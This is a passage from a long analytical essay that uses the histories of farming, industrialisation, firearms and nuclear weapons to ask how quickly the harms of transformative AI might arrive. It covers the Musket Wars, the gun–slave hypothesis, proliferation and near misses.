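The argument is weakest in its step from research effort to finished technology. Thirteen times as much research effort does not produce thirteen times as many tested drugs, because trials take time and need patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would move faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. The slow view's point about diffusion still applies to products that need customers, though much less to the four routes described above. A compressed century would be most dangerous if it produced weapons that a state could build quickly from existing parts, or that could copy themselves.

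### Are harmful transitions getting shorter?

Another argument for speed is based on the two largest technological transitions in history, farming and industry. Farming produced more food and many more people, but it also brought most of them malnutrition, worse health and shorter lives. On this account, the harmful period lasted around 10,000 years for farming and closer to 100 years for industry. If the next great transition follows the same trend, its harmful period might be far shorter and far more intense.

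The industrial case rests largely on the "urban penalty", the higher death rate among people who lived in towns. British death rates rose in the mid-nineteenth century, especially among children, as workers crowded into polluted cities where disease spread easily. Better sanitation later offset part of the rise. John Snow traced cholera in London to its source in 1854, and by the mid-1870s London had built new sewers and Parliament had passed a Public Health Act.

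The argument is aimed at people who are reassured by the idea that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that view, compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. The comparison gives good reason to expect long-run benefits, but much less reason to expect that the people living through the change will enjoy them.

The trend is a very weak basis for forecasting how long the next harmful phase will last, because it has only two data points. The next phase would last one year if each phase is a hundredth as long as the one before, but ten years if each is the square root of the one before, measured in years. Both rules fit the past data perfectly. The data points also measure how long harm lasted, so even a real trend in them would not show that the lag before harm begins is shrinking.

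The choice of cases is also disputable. Electricity and telecommunications brought benefits quickly and with fewer side effects, and vaccines and modern sanitation helped people almost from the start. Defenders of the trend answer that electrification alone was a much smaller revolution than industrialisation. They also separate technologies that help people directly, such as vaccines, from those that change who holds power or how people produce things, which tend to favour the already powerful. The distinction is plausible, but it looks like an after-the-fact explanation for the cases that did not fit.

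People also disagree about how to measure the harm. Farming supported many more lives but made the average life worse, so judging its effect depends on whether one counts averages or totals. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the long run, which would reduce farming's share of the blame. For industry, critics point out that large cities had been deadly since Roman times and that children worked long before there were factories, so some of the suffering predated industry. The usual reply is that places that industrialised early show clear evidence of great harm from pollution. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that the bad period lasted a hundred years.

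A more hopeful objection is that modern institutions handle disruption better. Oil has damaged many poorly governed countries, but Norway, which already had strong institutions, used its oil well. Defenders of the trend reply that oil was a far smaller part of Norway's economy than it was in the countries it damaged. They agree that institutions matter and that regulation eventually stopped the worst industrial abuses. But in Britain, twenty-one years passed between Snow's work on cholera and the Public Health Act of 1875. A response that slow could still help when the harmful phase lasted a century, but it would come too late if the phase lasted a year.

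## Firearms: centuries from invention, sometimes only years after arrival

Most of the peoples who suffered badly from guns had not invented them. They met a finished weapon that others had spent centuries improving, and the harm came much sooner after its arrival than after its invention. Firearms look like the best historical case for calamities that unfold over generations only when the time is counted from invention, since about a thousand years separate the first gunpowder from the machine gun.

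### From gunpowder to the repeating rifle

Chinese alchemists had discovered gunpowder by the ninth century. One of their texts warns that people who heated sulphur and saltpetre with honey had burned their hands and faces, and the house they were working in. A military manual of 1044 gives recipes for gunpowder weapons, and by the next century soldiers were fixing tubes of powder to spears as short-range flamethrowers. Metal guns followed in the thirteenth century. European records of guns begin in the 1320s, and in 1326 Florence ordered cannon for its defence.

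Early handguns were slow and inaccurate. The table lists the main steps that made them deadlier.

| Step | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Matchlock | Fifteenth century | A trigger lowers a smouldering cord onto the powder, so the shooter can aim with both hands on the gun |
| Flintlock | Early 1600s, standard in European armies by about 1700 | A flint strikes a spark, so the gun is more reliable and needs no burning cord |
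| Rifling | About 1500, common in armies from the 1850s | Grooves in the barrel spin the bullet, raising the useful range from about 100 metres to several hundred |
| Metal cartridge | 1840s to 1860s | Bullet, powder and primer form one unit that loads from the rear, so a soldier can reload lying down |
| Repeating action | 1860, standard for infantry from the 1880s | A soldier can fire about fifteen aimed shots a minute, against two or three with a musket |

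Rifling took about 350 years to come into wide military use. A rifled barrel needs a tight-fitting bullet, which took too long to ram down from the muzzle in battle. Claude-Étienne Minié's bullet of 1849 solved this by sliding in loosely and expanding when the gun fired. The delay fits the slow view, in which a working device can take a long time to become useful. But people spent that time making guns more lethal, so the delay did little for safety.

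The date when firearms first caused mass harm is uncertain. Armies carried them throughout the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, which killed millions of people in central Europe, but most victims died of hunger and disease. Four centuries earlier, the Mongols had conquered much of Asia mainly with bows. Depending on how many deaths one thinks guns added to wars like these, the harm could have started anywhere from the fifteenth century to the nineteenth, an onset lag of six hundred to a thousand years from the first gunpowder.

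### New Zealand's Musket Wars

Māori first encountered muskets in 1642, when the Dutch explorer Abel Tasman's crews fired on their canoes, and again in 1769, when James Cook's ship arrived. But they owned very few until European ships began calling regularly in the early nineteenth century. They first used muskets in a battle between Māori groups in 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui on the northern coast. About 500 Ngāpuhi warriors from the far north brought a few guns, but their rivals, the Ngāti Whātua, ambushed them and killed between 150 and 300.

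A few slow-loading muskets had evidently not been enough at Moremonui, and Hongi Hika, who survived the battle and became the Ngāpuhi war leader, set out to acquire hundreds. He protected missionaries, whose settlement attracted ships, and used captives to grow potatoes that he could trade for guns. By 1818 his war parties were raiding the Bay of Plenty with muskets. In 1820 he travelled to England, where George IV gave him a suit of armour. He arrived home by way of Sydney on 12 July 1821 with several hundred more muskets.

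On 5 September, Hongi besieged Mauinaina, a fortified village in what is now Auckland, with 2,000 men and 1,000 muskets. His army took the village and massacred its inhabitants. The attack came about 180 years after Tasman's visit, fifty years after Cook's, fourteen years after the first use of muskets in a Māori battle, and less than eight weeks after the large shipment arrived.

Māori groups fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids between 1806 and 1845. Estimates of the dead range from 20,000 to 40,000, which may equal 20% to 40% of the starting population of very roughly 100,000. France, by comparison, lost about 3.5% of its population in the First World War. The Māori death toll and population are both very uncertain, because nobody took a census before the wars and much of the evidence comes from oral tradition. The deaths were also spread over four decades, when new diseases were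 killing people too.

In late 1835 the fighting reached the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, where the Moriori had renounced war long before. Around 900 people from two Māori groups arrived by European ship, armed with muskets, clubs and axes. Within weeks they began killing Moriori. They killed about 300 and enslaved about 1,700. The ship probably mattered more than the guns, though, because the Moriori had decided not to fight.

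Māori groups fought to avenge earlier defeats before muskets arrived, and some historians see these wars largely as a continuation of customary warfare. Potatoes, another import, helped feed war parties on much longer expeditions. The new trade also gave leaders a reason to take captives, who could grow more food to exchange for guns.

By the mid-1830s most groups had muskets and had rebuilt their fortifications to withstand them, so attackers could no longer expect an easy victory. Exhaustion, the spread of Christianity and British annexation in 1840 also helped end the wars, although historians disagree about how much each mattered. The harm was worst while some groups had many guns and their neighbours had few. The further spread of guns then seems to have reduced the killing, which complicates the assumption that harm grows with the number of users.

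### Guns and the Atlantic slave trade

In West Africa, the exchange of captives for guns lasted much longer, partly because European traders kept buying captives for American plantations. They had brought guns since the fifteenth century but sold few at first, because matchlocks worked badly in the tropics and the Catholic Church forbade their sale to non-Christians (Whatley, 2017, *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*). Dutch and English traders, mostly Protestants, had no such prohibition, and by the 1680s the more reliable flintlock was replacing the matchlock.

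By the 1690s flintlocks were changing how armies fought along the Lower Guinea Coast. In 1701 Asante, a new confederation in what is now Ghana, won its independence from the neighbouring state of Denkyira, partly by obtaining guns and blocking Denkyira's supply. It then expanded rapidly. Asante's rise came more than two centuries after the first guns reached the coast, but only ten or twenty years after reliable ones arrived in large numbers.

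England's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 guns a year in the early 1680s. By the end of the eighteenth century, British traders were shipping between 150,000 and 200,000 a year, according to one estimate that Whatley cites.

According to the gun–slave hypothesis, these guns made it easier to capture people, whom the captors then sold for more guns. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described an arms race in which states had to "raid or be raided", because a state that refused to sell captives could not buy the muskets it needed for defence. Radburn (2021), in *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807*, calls firearms the most controversial goods that Britons exchanged for captives.

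Whatley tested the hypothesis with annual British figures for 1699 to 1807. Customs officers did not list guns separately, so he used gunpowder instead. He also used the number of captives British ships bought and the total value of the goods traded for them. Gunpowder and captives rose together, with a correlation of 0.80, but two series that both grow for a century will usually correlate whether or not one affects the other.

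He therefore estimated the long-run relationship among the three series and looked at what happened after years in which gunpowder exceeded the level this relationship predicted. Leaving out the other terms, his test is

change in ln S(t) = α · G(t − 1)

where *S* is the number of captives bought in year *t* and *G* is the previous year's excess gunpowder, measured in logarithms. The delay of a year matters because traders exchange guns for captives on the spot, but raids take time. If α is positive, extra gunpowder in one year comes before extra captives in the next, as one would expect if people used it in raids.

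The first estimate of α was 0.12, but an effect that large would appear by chance about one time in five. Whatley thought other slave traders were obscuring the effect, since an African army could use British powder to take captives and then sell them to the French. When he gave more weight to years in which the British dominated their main ports, α rose to 0.15, a result that would appear by chance about one time in nineteen. On that estimate, gunpowder 10% above its long-run level led to roughly 1.5% more captives the following year. Larger slave exports, in turn, brought in more gunpowder for two or three years.

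Whatley then repeated the test with other imports in place of gunpowder. Most had no clear effect. Wrought iron did, which fits the hypothesis because that category probably included guns. But glass, one class of textiles and miscellaneous manufactures also had an effect. Glass beads aren't used to capture people, so part of the gunpowder effect may reflect something more general, such as merchants with more goods being able to buy more captives. Whatley says his result survives these tests, which seems slightly overstated.

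His other approach relied on Britain's wars. The gunpowder industry expanded during them and had spare capacity when peace came, so mills could sell cheap powder to Africa for reasons unrelated to African politics. This approach gave a slightly larger effect, of 0.18 to 0.19. However, peace also made the Atlantic safer for slave ships, which could have directly raised the number of captives. Spare capacity also predicts gunpowder exports only moderately well.

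Whatley's five-year multipliers of 0.36 to 0.40 imply that a 1% increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by about 0.4% over five years. He writes that the average increase was 50%, the study's most dramatic figure, but this appears to be a slip.

Other historians object to the hypothesis itself. John Thornton argues that African rulers were building larger armies for their own reasons and bought guns to equip them. Philip Curtin regarded many captives as by-products of political wars. Supporters of this view often cite an Asante king who said, "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief". But he was speaking to a British envoy more than a decade after Britain abolished its slave trade, so he had good reason to distance himself from slave raiding.

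David Northrup's objection is more specific. He thinks people in the hinterland of the Bight of Biafra, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, mostly used their guns for hunting, self-defence and funerals. Whatley replies with later research showing that the Aro, a network of traders, used force extensively as they expanded there in the mid-eighteenth century. Responses to guns also varied in Central Africa. *Giacomo Macola, The Gun in Central Africa* (2018), a review of Macola's book on the region, reports his argument that political elites and their warriors made their own choices about guns, including whether to resist them.

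These objections weaken the claim that guns caused the slave trade, which began before Africans bought many guns and depended on demand from the Americas. They give much less reason to think that the effects of guns were slow. If Whatley is even roughly right, a change in the supply of gunpowder affected the number of captives within a year.

### Machine guns

Richard Gatling, an American inventor of farm machinery, patented a hand-cranked rapid-fire gun on 4 November 1862, during the American Civil War, according to American Heritage's *1862 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* (2024). Gatling later wrote that the idea came to him in 1861, as he watched troops leave Indianapolis and saw the sick and the dead return. Most of the dead had died of disease. He reasoned that a gun that could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred" would make large armies unnecessary, so fewer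 men would fall ill. HistoryNet dates this explanation to 1877, well after the gun went on sale, so he may have been making his motives sound better than they were.

Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, shared this hope. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the blogger dynomight, describes an 1876 conversation in which Nobel said he wanted to create a weapon so destructive that wars would "become altogether impossible".

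Hiram Maxim's gun of 1884 used the recoil from each shot to load the next, so a soldier could fire about 600 rounds a minute by holding down the trigger instead of turning a crank. Nine years later, British colonial forces used Maxims against the Ndebele in southern Africa. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, a British and Egyptian army with Maxims killed about 10,000 of its opponents in one morning and lost fewer than fifty men. The army's artillery and magazine rifles also did much of the killing, so the death toll doesn't measure the effect of machine guns alone.

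Omdurman came 36 years after Gatling's patent and 14 after Maxim's gun, but only two years after the invasion of Sudan began. The battle showed European armies what modern firepower could do to massed infantry. Their observers also saw machine guns used against attacking troops in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many officers nevertheless concluded that determined infantry could still win if they accepted heavy losses.

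By 1914 European states were mobilising armies of millions, the opposite of what Gatling had hoped. Machine guns were still fairly scarce. A German infantry regiment of about 3,000 men had six, and a British battalion of about 1,000 had two. But machine guns, together with rifles and barbed wire, made attacks across open ground so deadly that both sides on the Western Front dug in and turned increasingly to artillery to break the deadlock.

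Artillery killed more soldiers than machine guns and rifles combined. British army doctors examined a sample of more than 200,000 wounded men and attributed about 58% of their wounds to shells and mortar bombs and 39% to bullets, close to the French figures given earlier. Historians commonly put artillery's share of combat deaths at around 60%, but this is partly an extrapolation because many of the dead never reached a doctor who could record the cause.

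Even the smaller share due to bullets amounts to millions of deaths. Machine-gun deaths reached this scale 30 years after Maxim's gun, or 52 years after Gatling's patent. Either figure supports the view that the largest harm took decades, but the warning from earlier massacres in Africa did little to protect European soldiers.

### Deaths outside war

Firearms now kill about 260,000 people a year. Think Global Health's *A roadmap to effective gun violence policy* (2026) puts the total for the past decade at about 2.6 million. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause worldwide, gave almost the same annual number for 2017. *Global burden and trends of firearm violence in 204 countries/territories* reports about 174,000 deaths from violence that year, 64,000 from suicide and 23,000 from accidents. These totals are uncertain. The same project's estimate for 2016, in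 *Global mortality from firearms, 1990−2016*, was 251,000, with a plausible range of 195,000 to 276,000.

At this rate, guns kill as many people about every four months as poison gas killed in the whole First World War. No single event accounts for much of the total, and *Firearm violence* reports that only about 10% of the deaths occur in armed conflict. Some of the victims would have died even without guns, since some killers would have used knives and some people would have died by suicide in other ways. But the choice of weapon matters a great deal. Think Global Health reports that a gun in the home makes a young person three to four times more likely to die in a suicide attempt.

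Governments often act after a single shocking event, having tolerated a much larger number of deaths spread over years. Australia tightened its gun laws and bought back many guns after a gunman killed 35 people in 1996. Average yearly firearm deaths fell from 3.6 per 100,000 people in 1979–96 to 1.2 in 1997–2013. The rate was already falling before the massacre, so the new laws can't explain the whole drop, but the case suggests that people can still reduce the harm from a very old technology.

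The harm can also return quickly. South Africa tightened its gun laws in 2000, and its rate of gun deaths had halved by 2011. Officials later relaxed licensing, and police guns ended up with criminals. Gun murders rose by 35% between 2021–22 and 2022–23, with no new invention to explain the increase.

Countries with access to similar weapons also have very different gun death rates. Guns killed 45.8 people per 100,000 in Venezuela and 13.2 in the United States in 2023, according to Global Burden of Disease figures published by Pew Research Center. Gun ownership, laws, policing and the drug trade all help explain such gaps, much as feuds and trade helped determine the effects of muskets in New Zealand and West Africa.

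The long history of gunpowder therefore shows how slowly people can develop a weapon, but it is a poor guide to how long a society has once the finished weapon arrives. In New Zealand and on the Gold Coast, societies had ten or twenty years at most, and far less once a group already at war could buy large numbers of guns.

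## Nuclear weapons: a fast bomb, a slow spread and a war that has not come

The gun started out as a weak weapon that people improved over centuries, but the atomic bomb killed at least 110,000 people less than seven years after the discovery that made it possible, when only one country had it. Since then the bomb has spread to other countries far more slowly than many people feared, and no country has used one in war again. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite nuclear weapons, depending on whether they count the years to the first bomb, the years other states took to get one, or the years without a nuclear war.

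### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that it seemed to turn into much lighter elements. Their colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split. Nobody had expected this, but physicists had studied the nucleus so closely during the 1930s that they soon understood the basic process, according to Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. By March 1939 groups in Paris and New York had measured how many neutrons each split nucleus released, and there were enough to split further nuclei, so a chain reaction looked possible.

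Money arrived more slowly, and in March 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, two émigrés working in New York, had $6,000 from the American government for their experiments. In Birmingham around the same time, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, rather than tons. The hard part was separating it from ordinary uranium, which is chemically identical. A year later a team at Berkeley isolated plutonium, another possible bomb material, which a reactor could make from ordinary uranium.

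The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, five times the original estimate, and at its peak employed nearly one American in a thousand (Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*). Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received only 4% of the money (Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*). Most of the rest went into factories to make uranium-235 and plutonium.

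The Manhattan Project saved time by doing at once what engineers normally do in order. It pursued several ways of making bomb material, and began some of them with little idea of how much a bomb would need. In October 1942 the estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten, according to the blogger Bayesian Investor (2022). Soon afterwards one expert was 99% confident that the leading method of producing plutonium would work, while another gave it a 1% chance. The builders also skipped pilot plants, the small trial factories that normally come between a laboratory and full production. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the intermittent shutdowns and constant troubleshooting that followed. Even so, the project went from laboratory research to Hiroshima in only two and a half years.

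Many of the scientists on the American bomb programme had fled fascist Europe, and fear of a German bomb secured its funding and staff, according to the Physics History Network. But Germany never committed the resources for a real production programme, so the Americans had almost no competition. They carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A country may therefore start a crash programme only because it believes a rival has one, even if that belief is wrong.

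The bombing of Hiroshima came about six years and eight months after the discovery of fission in 1938, a third of Clancy's twenty-year rule of thumb for turning science into technology. The lag is eleven years if counted from 1934, when Fermi split uranium without recognising it, and forty-nine if counted from 1896, when Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity. The 1938 date is the most useful for a forecaster, because before then nobody knew of a practical way to release the energy. Bhidé is right that the combination of ready science, nearly unlimited money and a world war was exceptional, but it shows how short the lag can be.

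### The death toll

The first test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, on 6 August, and Nagasaki on 9 August.

Wellerstein (2020) explains in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* that estimates of the dead cluster around two totals. American officials in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 deaths at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki, or 110,000 altogether. In 1977, a group of Japanese and international scientists estimated 140,000 and 70,000, or 210,000 altogether. The totals differ largely because nobody knows how many people were in the two cities at the time. The later study added groups that the first had missed, including commuters and Korean forced labourers. Stafford Warren, who led the Manhattan Project's casualty survey, told Congress that he had no definitive figures that were "more than a guess".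 Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two totals.

Most of these estimates cover deaths within a few months. Hiroshima's official estimate, for example, is about 140,000 deaths by the end of December 1945, with a range of 130,000 to 150,000 (Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Why don’t we know the exact death toll from the bombing?*). Radiation sickness took days or weeks to kill, and some survivors developed cancer years later, but most of the harm was immediate.

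The bomb's own contribution is harder to judge, because many of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki might have occurred without it. American aircraft had killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 with ordinary incendiaries, and they could have burned these two cities as well. The bomb was new mainly in that it let a single aircraft do so much damage. American analysts estimated after the war that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with conventional bombs would have taken 220 B-29s.

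### How far the bomb jumped ahead

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, tried to measure this change in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The paper compares explosives by how much TNT it would take to match the blast from one kilogram of each. By this measure, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend.

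A rough version of the calculation shows where that number comes from. Between the first gunpowder and 1942, the best explosive became about 3.5 times as powerful per kilogram, in about 1,140 years. The Nagasaki bomb was then about 2,500 times as powerful per kilogram as the best chemical explosive. If progress is exponential, the number of years needed for that jump at the old pace is

1,140 × ln(2,500) / ln(3.5) ≈ 7,100

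Under other assumptions about the trend, the figure is still more than three thousand years. The rapid gains also continued after the war. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive was less than twice as effective as TNT in 1940, 4,500 times as effective in 1945 and 5 million times as effective in 1960.

Chemical explosives could never have reached that power, because chemical bonds hold far less energy than atomic nuclei. AI Impacts attributes the jump to this gap. The seven-thousand-year figure is therefore not a forecast of how long people would otherwise have waited.

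Early atomic bombs did not make explosive power clearly cheaper. An additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. Including the cost of the whole project raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the bomb price covers the entire weapon. Someone tracking only the cost of destruction in 1945 could have missed the change, which was obvious in the explosive power a single aircraft could carry.

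### Ten nuclear states in sixty years

Other countries took much longer to get the bomb. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and South Africa announced its arsenal only after dismantling it, so the dates for those two are estimates.

| State | First test or presumed weapon | Years after Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
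| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 |
| Israel | About 1967, presumed | 22 |
| India | May 1974 | 29 |
| South Africa | About 1979, since dismantled | 34 |
| Pakistan | May 1998, probably able to build one by the late 1980s | 53 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 |

Nine states had nuclear weapons in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). No state has joined them in the twenty years since North Korea's first test. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, but sent them to Russia.

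President Kennedy told reporters on 21 March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*). He also described a possible world in the 1970s with "15 or 20 or 25" of them. By the end of 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, and counting India because of its single test.

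Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so it did not quite fail. He was defending his attempts to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and he said the numbers might rise "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban less than five months later. Kennedy also had a reason to stress the danger, since he needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. His numbers are better evidence of what well-informed people thought possible than of what they thought likely. Experts have since made 25-year forecasts of proliferation that are easier to score.

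A group of Manhattan Project scientists, including Szilard, made a narrower prediction in the Franck report of June 1945, which dynomight quotes. They warned that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself "for more than a few years" and that an arms race was certain without international control. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, with help from spies in the American project. The scientists were right about the most important rival, even though the bomb spread slowly to other countries.

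### Why so few states built the bomb

Technical difficulty, especially in making uranium-235 or plutonium, partly explains the slow spread of nuclear weapons. But determined states did not need generations to build them. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its full-scale programme in 1945. Britain took less than six years from its formal decision, and China less than ten, although it was very poor. Pakistan took about fifteen. Difficulty also does not explain why Canada, Japan and West Germany, which had the money and the engineers, never built a weapon.

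Alliances account for some of those cases. The United States promised to defend its allies with its own nuclear weapons, and it still keeps some in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. At the same news conference, Kennedy described a proposed NATO nuclear force as an answer to a need the Europeans had raised. Washington could also threaten to withdraw its protection, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work. But Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies, and Sweden gave up a serious weapons programme in the 1960s while it was neutral. A researcher told DW that Sweden changed its nuclear policy drastically only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Sweden joined NATO.

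The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is harder to assess. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, South Africa joined only after giving up its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. So no state has openly tested a first weapon while bound by the treaty. That record is impressive, but states that did not want a bomb had little reason to stay out, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member.

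The treaty is now under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, the third failure in a row, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (Inkstick, 2026) describes Tehran as facing a choice about whether to stay in the treaty while the United States wages war on it. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of whether to withdraw, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

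Perhaps most governments did not want the bomb. It is expensive, it makes a country a target, and it is of little use in most disputes. Kennedy's figures make more sense as a count of countries that could have built one than of countries that would. But if a government lost interest because an ally protected it or a treaty restrained its neighbours, lack of interest is not a separate cause. Around thirty states have explored nuclear weapons at some point, so interest was fairly common, though few states were determined to build them.

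Alliances and limited interest probably explain most of the restraint among rich countries, while technical difficulty delayed some poorer ones. The treaty's own effect could be large or small. Much of the delay seems to have come from what governments did. If so, the slow spread shows that precautions can work and is not a reason to take fewer of them.

The number of nuclear states also does not show how quickly the existing ones built up their arsenals. *Producing Collapse* (Mian and Pelopidas, 2022) puts the American arsenal at about 7,000 weapons in 1958 and 20,000 in 1960. The explosive power of the 1960 arsenal was more than a million times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1961 the White House asked the American military chiefs how many people their war plan would kill. They answered 600 million within six months, not counting Americans who might die in Soviet retaliation.

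That was about a fifth of humanity, twice the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. Reaching that capacity had taken sixteen years from Hiroshima, and only four states had tested a bomb by then. Since the 1980s, the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from more than 70,000 to 12,187, even as the number of nuclear states has grown.

### Near misses

None of those weapons has exploded in a war, but several incidents might have led to one. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it was carrying a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him down. Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain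 gave such an order or would have fired. Most of the evidence comes from memories recorded decades later, so historians may never settle the matter.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently misled the satellites. But Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and Soviet commanders would probably have waited for their ground radars, which would have shown no missiles. Those who think the danger was serious argue that Soviet leaders were unusually nervous that year and would have had only minutes to decide.

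A French case was less dangerous, but it suggests that the public list of incidents is incomplete. In the 1960s a Mirage IV bomber took off with a nuclear weapon because of a technical failure. Admiral Jean Philippon, the presidential chief of staff, admitted in his memoirs that he never told President de Gaulle. Mian and Pelopidas argue that officials have strong incentives to hide such failures, since people tolerate no mistakes with nuclear weapons and deterrence relies on their appearing in control. They cite the journalist Eric Schlosser's calculation that if someone had stolen or detonated a single American weapon, the control system would still have had a success rate of 99.99857%.

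Others give more credit to deterrence. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the near-certainty of devastating retaliation has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s. On this view, leaders grow more careful as a crisis gets worse, and several people who do not want a war have a chance to stop a single error from starting one. Arkhipov and Petrov can be examples of this caution as easily as of luck. But near misses are a biased sample, because an incident that nobody stopped would have been a war instead.

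War games do little to settle the question. Mian and Pelopidas note that the best-known designers of such games in the early 1960s could not get a nuclear war to start. They see this as a failure of imagination, although a supporter of deterrence could take it as evidence that leaders would hold back. General John Hyten, who then led the American nuclear forces, said in 2018 that his command's yearly exercise always ended in global nuclear war. But the exercise is designed to practise for such a war, so that ending is not strong evidence either.

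### What eighty-one years without a nuclear war can show

The quiet record itself provides some evidence about the risk, though less than it may seem to. If the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

(1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the 81 years since 1945. The last column gives the chance of at least one nuclear war between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 if the same risk continues.

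| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a nuclear war | Chance of a nuclear war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% |
| 1% | 44% | 52% |
| 3% | 8% | 90% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

A 10% yearly risk of nuclear war is practically impossible to reconcile with the absence of one so far, and a 5% risk would mean the world has been very lucky. A 3% risk can't be ruled out entirely. A 1% risk is easily consistent with the record, and it would make a nuclear war this century slightly more likely than not.

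The record also does little to separate a low annual risk from a moderate one. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%. Someone who began by thinking those two risks equally likely should now raise the probability of the lower one from one-half to about two-thirds.

The risk of nuclear war was certainly not the same every year, but that variation doesn't make the absence of war better evidence of safety. Survival depends roughly on the total risk over the period, and a single crisis can account for much of it. Kennedy reportedly said after the Cuban missile crisis that the odds of war had seemed to him between one in three and even. If he was right, and if such a war would have become nuclear, those thirteen days carried as much risk as forty to seventy years at 1% a year. His figure was a guess, and many historians would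 choose a lower one.

The past is also a weaker guide because the conditions that kept the peace might not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Pimpale worries that a large lead in AI could one day let a country disarm a rival before the rival could retaliate.

### Deaths from nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons have also done slow harm. Between 1945 and 1980, states exploded more than 500 of them in the atmosphere, spreading radioactive material around the world. Soldiers, workers, uranium miners and people who lived downwind received some of the highest doses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Remembering Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 75 Years After* describes some of this exposure as deadly. Nearly everyone else received a much smaller dose through food, air and rain.

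In 1991 a study for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a group that campaigns against the weapons, estimated that fallout from these tests would cause about 430,000 fatal cancers by 2000 and about 2.4 million in the long run. The long-run figure is so high partly because radioactive carbon from the tests will remain in the environment for thousands of years. If the first figure is right, fallout had killed two to four times as many people by 2000 as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did.

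These deaths are calculated, however, by assuming that even a tiny dose of radiation adds a proportionally tiny risk of cancer and multiplying that risk by billions of people. Scientists dispute this assumption at very low doses, and doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other, so the true number could be considerably lower. But even a fraction of the estimate would be a mass calamity, with a delay of years or decades and few victims able to identify the cause.

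People responded to this harm, much as the slow view would predict. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts how protests against the health effects of testing led to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. By then, nine years after the Pacific accident, most of the fallout was already in the environment. France and China did not join the treaty, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

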